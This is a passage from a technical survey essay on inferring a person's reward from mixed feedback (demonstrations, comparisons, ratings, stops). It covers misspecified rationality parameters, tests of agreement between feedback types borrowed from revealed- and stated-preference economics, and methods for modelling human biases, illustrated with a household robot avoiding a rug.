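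Demonstrations may have been so damaging because the observer assumed a higher β for them than for any other type of feedback and treated each action as a separate choice. It therefore counted a path of 18 moves as 18 nearly perfect decisions. If a single action falls short of the best one by 0.5, the observer gives it a probability of at most 0.7% under the true reward.

The grids also had only one demonstration, so there were no others to offset its errors. When 64 comparisons are close to coin tosses, about half favour each side and their errors largely cancel. As written, the training objective averages the log-likelihood within each feedback type before adding the types together, so one demonstration can count for as much as all 64 comparisons. The demonstration was also the only feedback based on purposeful behaviour. The comparisons, ratings and stops concerned ten-step stretches of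 random wandering, many of which may never have come near the goal.

If these explanations are right, combining demonstrations with other feedback isn't inherently dangerous. A lower assumed β or a few more demonstrations might have prevented most of the damage.

The test also covered only one kind of error, which made the feedback noisier but never pushed it consistently in the wrong direction. Apart from the altered constants and the extra noise in the ratings, the simulated person followed the same formulas as the observer. Someone who always underestimates how far the robot will slide would make errors in the same direction, and over 64 comparisons those errors would reinforce one another. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simulated feedback and that real people may have systematic biases.

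### Combining feedback without separate βs

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Yannick Metz and colleagues, treats all feedback as free of error, which amounts to making every β infinite. The researchers simulated six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that score a cluster of similar moves, and comparisons between such clusters. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pieces of each type, then combined the models either by a plain average or by giving more weight to those with less uncertainty.

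Combining the types matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that using some of the six types works better than using all of them. Weighting by uncertainty doesn't replace a β. The method measures uncertainty by how much several copies of a reward model disagree, and if the person makes the same mistake consistently, the copies may all learn it and agree.

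Metz and colleagues also added noise to each feedback type. As the noise increased, the rewards inferred from ratings and comparisons became much less similar to the true reward, while those inferred from demonstrations started out less accurate but changed less. This is nearly the reverse of what Baur and colleagues found. The two teams modelled demonstrations differently, so their results are only loosely comparable, but the difference is consistent with the idea that having only one demonstration caused much of the problem.

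In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown and colleagues turn all feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above the robot's own attempts, and bad ones rank below them. The probability of each ranking still includes a β, but the value often doesn't matter. For a comparison of route a with a worse route b, the penalty that the program tries to reduce is

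log(1 + exp(−β · [r(a) − r(b)]))

The penalty for a ranking of a above b is below log 2 exactly when r(a) is greater than r(b), for any positive β. Brown and colleagues prove that if the total penalty, without any extra terms, is below log 2, the inferred reward agrees with every ranking in the data.

That guarantee applies only if some reward function satisfies all the rankings. Suppose a comparison ranks the route round the rug above the corner, and a demonstration implies the opposite. No reward function can then bring the total penalty below log 2, and the best compromise depends on the βs and the number of rankings on each side. A wrong β can therefore change the inferred order of the routes only when the feedback types conflict.

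Brown and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks, none with a wrong β, running each setting 16 times and keeping the total amount of feedback roughly constant. It outperformed the usual practice of learning from demonstrations first and then fine-tuning with comparisons, but no mixture of feedback was best on every task. Good demonstrations alone worked best for a four-legged robot and for landing the spacecraft, where Baur and colleagues found the same. Comparisons with good demonstrations were best for HalfCheetah, and a mixture of everything was best on a grid with a cliff.

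### How far a small error can spread

The corruption test changed constants by factors of 20 to 500. An engineer's mistakes may be smaller, but they may also concern the kind of errors a person makes, not just how often they make them. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer who knew about a person's bias usually learned the reward fairly well. One who assumed a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 10 did much worse, and the loss from this wrong assumption was far larger than the differences between biases. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a poor reward nearby because a better one lies too far ahead for them to consider. The observer assumes that the person considered both and concludes that the better reward can't be worth much more.

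Researchers disagree about whether a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a pessimistic theorem about actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward weights are wrong by more than 70% of the largest possible error. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact angles that appear in the data. Those angles are such a tiny part of the range that overall behaviour hardly changes, but the reward is inferred from them alone.

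Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, and they prove a more hopeful result for models whose likelihood has a single, clearly curved peak:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, which is 0 when the two are identical. The constant c is the minimum curvature of the log-likelihood. If a small change in the weights would make the data much less probable, c is large and the observer's possible error is smaller.

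With unlimited data, the same argument extends to several feedback types. If type i supplies a share sᵢ of the feedback, then

squared error ≤ 2 · Σ sᵢDᵢ / Σ sᵢcᵢ

A type that the observer models correctly has a D of 0, so it adds to the denominator but not the numerator, which is why the error was diluted in the rug example. With one demonstration for each stop, the formula limits the error in the goal's value to about 0.7, and the actual error was 0.5. If every route in a set of comparisons reaches the goal, the likelihood doesn't change with the goal's value, so c is 0 for that weight. Stops supply the missing curvature, but if the observer misreads them, the comparisons can't dilute the resulting error.

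Hong and colleagues tested their result with people as well as simulations. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game in which the position of the landing pad was the only unknown part of the reward. They often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate this play, then inferred the pad's position using a series of models that ranged from a nearly perfect player to the imitation. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the models approached the imitation, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but every model in the series lay directly between the wrong account of the players and the right one, whereas an engineer who improves a model of people in one respect may make it worse in another.

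Skalse and Abate (2022) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a single source of demonstrations and a Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only error that leaves the inferred reward's ranking of all policies unchanged. Many more errors are harmless if the robot needs only the best policy. It is then enough that the person is most likely to take the best action in each situation and has some chance of taking each of the others.

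Both results assume that the observer knows how the environment works and how heavily the person discounts the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank policies the same way. They prove that the distance can reach 0.5, which they regard as very large, however small the error in the assumed discount rate. The same is true of errors about where actions lead.

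Self-cancelling bonuses are again the reason. Suppose the person's reward includes a bonus of 1,000 for arriving at each place and a matching penalty for leaving it, and the two cancel when the person values each step at 99% of the one before. An observer who assumes 98% calculates a difference of 10 at every step, which is far larger than the reward for anything the person cares about in the room.

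A person's feelings about a rug are unlikely to contain hidden terms of 1,000. The theorem covers such terms because it applies to every possible reward function, but a reward defined by a few weights for rug, dirt and goal cannot include them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove the problem, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

They also prove that the Boltzmann model, like any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, offers no useful guarantee if the person's policy can differ even slightly from the predicted one. Skalse and Abate's longer paper from the same year extends this conclusion to optimal demonstrators. Someone who very slightly likes the rug behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly dislikes it, so a small error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. Their measure of the distance between rewards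 treats this reversal as the largest possible error because it doesn't account for the strength of the preference. The person may hardly mind the result, unless the robot goes to great lengths to act on the reversed preference.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between weights, because two reward functions with almost the same weights can rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that one reward function fits the data best, since several usually fit equally well. The two groups disagree partly about which cases matter. Hong and colleagues describe what usually happens when a reward has a few well-constrained weights, while Skalse and Abate describe what remains possible when the reward function is unrestricted. A household robot with a short list of features is closer to the case Hong and colleagues describe. For future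 work, Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of data, which fits the role of a second feedback type in the formula above.

Some researchers instead look for methods that still work when an assumption is wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a language model from comparisons. With enough data, their method gives the right result if either the formula for how people choose or the estimate of the reference policy (the model that training starts from) is correct. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several sources of comparisons to deviate from the ideal answers, as long as the total deviation stays within a limit. It proves upper and lower bounds on the learner's losses that grow in the same way with that limit. Both papers deal only with comparisons,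 so neither shows how to protect against a wrong assumption when the feedback is a mixture of stops and demonstrations.

### Tests with people's own feedback

Experiments that pool several kinds of feedback from real people have mostly tested whether the mixture works, not what happens when the model of one kind is wrong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons, with written reasons, to an existing set of human ratings of language-model answers. A reward model that combined the two scored 94.1 on the RewardBench benchmark, the best of more than 140 models in October 2024. Ratings and comparisons can therefore work well together, but the score doesn't measure how well either would make up for errors in the other. Because both types of feedback cover the same answers, data like these could also be used to estimate the ratio between their βs.

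Ratings from real people don't follow the formulas that simulations use. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a robot's attempts at a task. They often gave different ratings to attempts that earned similar rewards, which a simulated rater would seldom do. Robots trained on their ratings still did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings. This suggests that the method can tolerate some error in the rating model, at least in simple tasks where the ratings are the only feedback.

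Edits and written critiques are harder to fit into the framework. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats a user's correction of a language model's text as three kinds of evidence: a preference for the new version over the old, an example to imitate, and a reward signal. Because all three come from the same edit, multiplying their likelihoods as if they were independent would count that edit, and any mistake in it, three times.

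A critique can reveal errors that a comparison misses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) studies models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Training usually rewards these models only for picking the answer that people preferred, which a guess does half the time. The paper shows that a model's critique can be inconsistent with its pick, so the model may earn its reward with poor reasoning.

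A robot experiment from October 2026, reported in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, comes closest to the household example. Participants typed corrections of the kind that might tell a robot arm to keep coffee away from electronics, and the researchers combined these with experts' demonstrations on a real arm. Their method, FLEX, learned the intended reward by the end of a series of corrections and continued to perform well. The comparison methods got worse as corrections accumulated because they misidentified what the corrections were about and kept adding irrelevant features to the reward. No value of β would have fixed this. The researchers had assigned the preferences, and the demonstrations came from other people, so the experiment doesn't show how well one person's corrections would make up for errors in that same person's demonstrations.

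## Whether disagreement between feedback types can expose a wrong model of the person

Baur and colleagues could measure the harm from a wrong constant because they had written the true reward themselves. An engineer with a real person's feedback has no true reward to compare with, but disagreement between feedback types can be a sign that the model of the person is wrong. If two types cover the same reward gaps, the estimates from each must match on the gaps' relative sizes. When they don't, some part of the model is false.

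### A prediction that can fail

Suppose the person compares recordings of the robot halting at the edge of the rug with recordings of it crossing to the goal. They prefer halting to crossing three squares 88% of the time, and to crossing two squares 73% of the time. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first reward gap is twice the second. The person can also press a stop button when the robot sets off on either crossing. The β for stops is unknown, but it multiplies both reward gaps equally, so the log-odds of stopping must also have a ratio of 2 to 1.

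If the person stops the longer crossing 73% of the time and the shorter one 62% of the time, the log-odds are about 1 and 0.5, and the model passes. Halting is worth 0 and crossing n squares is worth g − nc, so halting is better than the longer crossing by 3c − g and better than the shorter one by 2c − g. The first gap is twice the second only if g equals c. Both feedback types imply that reaching the goal is worth as much as avoiding one square of rug, and neither estimate depends on β.

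Now suppose the person stops both crossings 73% of the time. The log-odds are then equal, which would mean that the third square of rug adds no penalty, and no β can reconcile that with the comparisons. Perhaps the person presses the button as soon as the robot touches the rug, however far it has to go. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states the violated rule in general form and calls it log-odds ratio invariance. If only the amount of noise differs between two conditions, the ratio of any two log-odds must stay the same.

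With d weights and n feedback types, the observer needs d + n − 1 independent equations to estimate the weights and the βs. Each additional independent equation is a prediction that could turn out false. The example has two weights, two types and four frequencies, which leaves one prediction. An observer with only enough feedback to make the estimates cannot check them.

Data from a single feedback type can also show that the model is wrong. If β is the same for every comparison, log-odds add up along a chain of options. In Xing's example, the person prefers the best route to the middle one 60% of the time and the middle one to the worst 60% of the time. They should then prefer the best to the worst about 69% of the time. The actual figure was 88%, so those comparisons can't share one β.

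Real frequencies are never exact, so the observer has to decide whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce. The usual method fits two models. One lets each feedback type have its own weights, and the other forces the weights to be the same and lets only the βs differ. The test statistic is

2 · (log-likelihood with separate weights − log-likelihood with shared weights)

When a single prediction is being tested and it is true, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If the person answered each of the four questions 100 times and the frequencies exactly matched those in the failing example, the statistic would be about 2.7, so the observer would not reject the model. Detecting a mismatch of this size four times out of five would take roughly 300 answers to each question, so a household robot could easily work for months with a wrong model that still passes the test.

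### Real choices and survey answers

Economists have tested models this way for decades. They call what people buy or do "revealed preferences" and what people say they would choose in a described situation "stated preferences". Real choices have consequences, but they are limited to existing products, whose price and quality often rise together. A survey can vary each feature separately and include products nobody sells yet, but the answers have no consequences for the respondent.

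Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating one model from both sources in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), with explicit allowance for biases and random errors in the survey answers. In the form that became standard, the two sources share the same tastes, and the survey has its own scale μ:

V_survey = μ · V_real

V is the part of the reward that the researcher's variables explain, and μ is the β for survey answers divided by the β for real choices. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the approach to intercity travel in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* and accurately reproduced the observed totals.

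Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that many marketing researchers overlooked the scale parameter. Noisier choices produce smaller coefficients, so two groups with identical tastes can have quite different coefficients. *Seasonality Effects on Consumers Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products* (2019) plotted the coefficients from two seasons against each other as an informal check before pooling the survey data. If the tastes are the same, the points lie near a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the ratio of the scales.

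The formal test compares the two fits described above. With K coefficients in each source, the separate models have 2K free parameters and the pooled model has K + 1, so pooling imposes K − 1 testable restrictions. It makes sense to test whether the scales are also equal only if the first test does not reject equal tastes. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* describes the same procedure for answers to different types of survey question, which is close to comparing feedback types.

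*Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* surveyed people in South Africa and Zimbabwe, asking them to choose between described implants. From a test statistic of 44.47 (p < 0.01), the researchers concluded that preferences differed between the countries. They therefore could not test for a difference in scale, and they modelled each country separately. That is sensible for two groups that may want different things. But one person's comparisons and stops are supposed to reflect the same wants, so the same result there would count against the model of the person.

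Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, estimated μ, the ratio of the β for hypothetical journeys to the β for real ones. A phone app recorded the travel of 100 people in Toronto and Montréal, and occasionally asked whether they would switch to another means of transport for a similar trip. In the simpler of two joint models, μ was 0.298. At that ratio, an option preferred strongly enough to be chosen for 88% of real trips would be chosen in only 64% of survey answers. Giving both sources the same β would have put far too much weight on the survey.

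The estimate of μ depends on the assumption that tastes are the same in both sources. The coefficients imply that an hour of travel time is worth about 28 Canadian dollars without the survey and 26 with it. These similar values are weak evidence for the assumption, because the survey answers could hardly have changed the result even if they reflected different tastes. The 622 answers made up only 4% of the data, and a low μ reduces their influence further.

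The value of an hour is a ratio of two coefficients, so β cancels from it, as it did from the number of squares of rug that the goal is worth. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that rescaling every coefficient equally leaves such ratios unchanged, but changing only the sensitivity to cost alters them. People may well care less about cost when the money is imaginary. A separate β for the survey can't correct for that, but with enough data the test of equal tastes should detect it.

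To estimate a scale, researchers must assume that at least one taste is equal in both sources, so they can only test whether the others are equal. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compares Scotland and Sweden, assumed that preferences about the purpose of the research were equal in both countries because they hadn't differed significantly in a model without separate scales. This seems a weak basis, because the two coefficients would look identical if Swedes cared twice as much about the purpose and answered with half the β.

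Tastes may also be similar without being equal. *Multitask Learning Deep Neural Networks to Combine Revealed and Stated Preference Data* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2019) trained neural networks on travel data from Singapore, combining people's actual choices with their answers to a survey that added self-driving cars to the existing options. The standard method makes a researcher choose in advance whether a coefficient is the same in both kinds of data or unrelated. The networks were instead trained with a penalty that grows with the difference. They predicted choices about 5% more accurately than the standard models, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to these softer constraints. This suggests that a robot could treat moderate disagreement between feedback types as a matter of degree. But disagreement would then be a weaker test of the robot's model of the person, since a model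 that can accommodate small disagreements will seldom fail.

Most of this work assumes a fairly strict link between what people say and what they do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the same hidden traits drive both. A job-seeker who gives a 90% chance of accepting every offer is clearly different from one who gives 90% at a high wage and 10% otherwise, even if both exaggerate. The researcher uses the answers to sort people into types, then compares the actual choices of people of the same type in different circumstances. This shows what would happen if the circumstances changed, provided the answers are detailed enough to separate the types and each type occurs in each circumstance.

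The method gives an exact result only if the same people supplied both the answers and the choices. When the two come from different samples, it gives a range. Suppose 60% of one group say they would stop a robot from crossing the rug, and 60% of another group do stop it. What people say and what they do might match for everybody, or for only 20% of people. Similar totals can therefore hide many people who act differently from how they say they would, which matters if an engineer collects comparisons from one group of users and stops from another.

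Méango and colleagues tried the method on an American survey of older people. Respondents said in 2016 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good and if it were poor, and the survey recorded in 2018 what had happened. Their answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The estimate from their actual choices was smaller, and the combined estimate was close to it. Méango and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap came more from bias in the answers than from hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

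They could attribute the disagreement to the answers because they had decided from the start to explain actual choices. An engineer whose demonstrations and comparisons disagree has no such rule for choosing between them. A demonstration is real behaviour but may be clumsy, while a comparison is only an opinion, but one the person had time to think about.

### Errors that pass the test

A test of agreement can't detect an error that affects every feedback type in the same way. In the table, reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward and each square of rug the robot crosses subtracts 1. β is 1 for comparisons and 0.5 for stops. The person's only error is that they sometimes overlook a third of the rug the robot crosses, so three squares look like two.

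| When the person overlooks a third of the rug | Prefers halting to crossing 3 squares | Prefers halting to crossing 2 squares | Stops a crossing of 3 squares | Stops a crossing of 2 squares | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 73% | 73% | 62% | Passes |
| Only when using the stop button | 88% | 73% | 62% | 54% | Fails |
| Always | 73% | 58% | 62% | 54% | Passes |

In the last row, the log-odds for each feedback type are in a ratio of 3 to 1. The observer concludes that the goal is worth 1.5 squares of rug, and the robot will cross 1.25 squares to reach it, although the person would be better off if it halted. Someone who saw the rug clearly and really valued the goal at 1.5 squares would behave the same way.

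The middle row fails, but that doesn't show which feedback type is at fault. The same four frequencies would come from a person who values the goal at 1.5 squares, uses the button accurately and exaggerates the rug by half when comparing recordings. An engineer will infer that the goal is worth one square if they trust the comparisons, or 1.5 squares if they trust the stops.

A third feedback type may help, depending on where the errors come from. If demonstrations agree with the comparisons but not with the stops, the stops seem more likely to be wrong. But if the person gives demonstrations and comparisons through the same overhead camera that makes the rug look larger, the stops may be the only accurate feedback.

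Engineers can also make a failure disappear by adding a parameter. Suppose that in the earlier failing example, where the person stops both crossings 73% of the time, the engineer allows for a habit of pressing the button:

log-odds of stopping = β · gap + h

The model now fits perfectly, with β = 0 and h = 1, so the stops contain no information about the reward. But fitting two parameters to two crossings leaves no prediction to check. To test the new explanation, the engineer needs a third crossing, say of four squares, which the person should again stop 73% of the time.

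Feedback types can also disagree because the person changed between giving one and the other. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on learning people's errors assumes that a person's way of acting stays fixed. Someone who demonstrates a task in their first week with a robot and compares recordings in their tenth may have become better at judging routes. The two types of feedback could then disagree even if the model of each was right at the time.

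At the other extreme, the reversed person allowed by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem passes every test of this kind.

### Putting biases into the model

Once a test has failed, the engineer has to say what kind of error the person makes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer this from conflicts between one person's choices in different situations. They model people who have false beliefs, or who discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4 now and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, $100 at once is worth 100 and $110 a day later is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100.

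In the paper's main example, someone walks through a small town to find lunch. On one occasion they head for a vegetarian café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way. On another they reach the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. A model with only random noise has trouble explaining the detour. Hyperbolic discounting explains both walks, since a person who doesn't foresee the temptation gives in to it and one who does avoids the shop.

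Evans and colleagues then showed the program three lunches, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same lunches, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support, since the true figure could be below half. The experiment also had no true preference to check against, so it shows at most that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's. The program worked from a short list of possible errors that the researchers had written, and started by treating the values within fixed ranges as equally likely.

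If the list includes the right bias, the person's errors can reveal things that perfect behaviour would hide. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan show this in *Human irrationality* with a simulated driver who has to merge between two cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whether or not they care about speed. One who looks only three steps ahead and cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake, so their driving gives their preference away. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to identify one of four reward functions:

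| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the observer gives the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Chan and colleagues found similar effects in randomly generated environments. Seven of the eight kinds of error they tried, including Boltzmann noise, could at some strength make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. They also proved that in some environments a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann chooser's reveals it completely. This extends the earlier point that noisy comparisons show the size of a reward gap as well as its direction.

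The benefit depends on the model being right. When the observer treated a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, the result was sometimes worse than keeping the initial beliefs. An approximate model of the bias often did much better. An observer who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong usually beat the Boltzmann assumption, and so did one who knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness. However, the observer in these simulations always had a good idea of what sort of error to look for, and a failed test doesn't provide that information.

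Well-chosen questions can reduce the need for a detailed model of the person. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades one kind of mistake against another. If someone stops a robot whenever the chance that it will cross the rug exceeds 20%, they treat a crossing as four times as bad as a needless stop. Cases where the outcome is obvious reveal little about this trade-off. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that uncertain decisions can reveal the exact trade-off even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

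### Learning the planner from data

A more ambitious approach is to learn the whole planner, without listing possible biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and return the actions a person would choose. They could then infer the reward by adjusting it until the network reproduced the person's behaviour.

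They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that data alone wouldn't be enough, so they added assumptions. Both of their methods assume that the person plans the same way in similar environments. The first also assumes that the observer knows the reward in some tasks. This makes it a version of calibration, but it learns a whole planner, whereas Ghosal and colleagues measured a single β. The second also assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

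Shah and colleagues tested both on twelve simulated people in grid worlds, using 8,000 demonstrations each time. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each score is the share of the available reward that a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward function.

| What the observer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes the person is optimal | 67.0% |
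| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the results depend on assuming that the person is near-optimal. Without that assumption, thousands of demonstrations barely helped the robot, because the network could not distinguish a person who pursues a reward from one who avoids its opposite.

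The learned planners also had a drawback, because a neural network plans only approximately. For people who made no random errors, an exact planner that wrongly assumed near-optimal behaviour scored 88–99%, usually better than the networks that had learned the bias, but it scored below 50% for four of the six people who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the benefit of learning the bias was smaller than the loss from approximate planning, and hoped for better networks. The loss may well be smaller with current methods, but they won't reduce the need for the extra assumptions in the same way.

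Their results also show that choosing a model by how well it predicts someone's actions can mean choosing one that infers their reward badly. When the demonstrator was optimal, the network with no starting assumption predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions in new grids, compared with 60–64% for the other networks, but the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good, yet its rewards earned the robot 98%.

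Later work tends to focus on particular mechanisms. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer how people's limited attention affects their plans, which might help when a person crosses the rug because they are looking at the furniture.

Biechy and colleagues tested their results about interventions on simulated users. Without interventions, statistical programs given up to 800 choices did no better than chance at distinguishing users with a fixed misperception from unbiased ones. For confirmation bias, 16 to 27 rounds with forced failures were enough to distinguish biased from unbiased users about 95% of the time. But Biechy and colleagues think even 16 forced failures in a row would drive real users away, and they say a system should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend testing people only with their consent, when little is at stake, and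 with evidence the person can verify.
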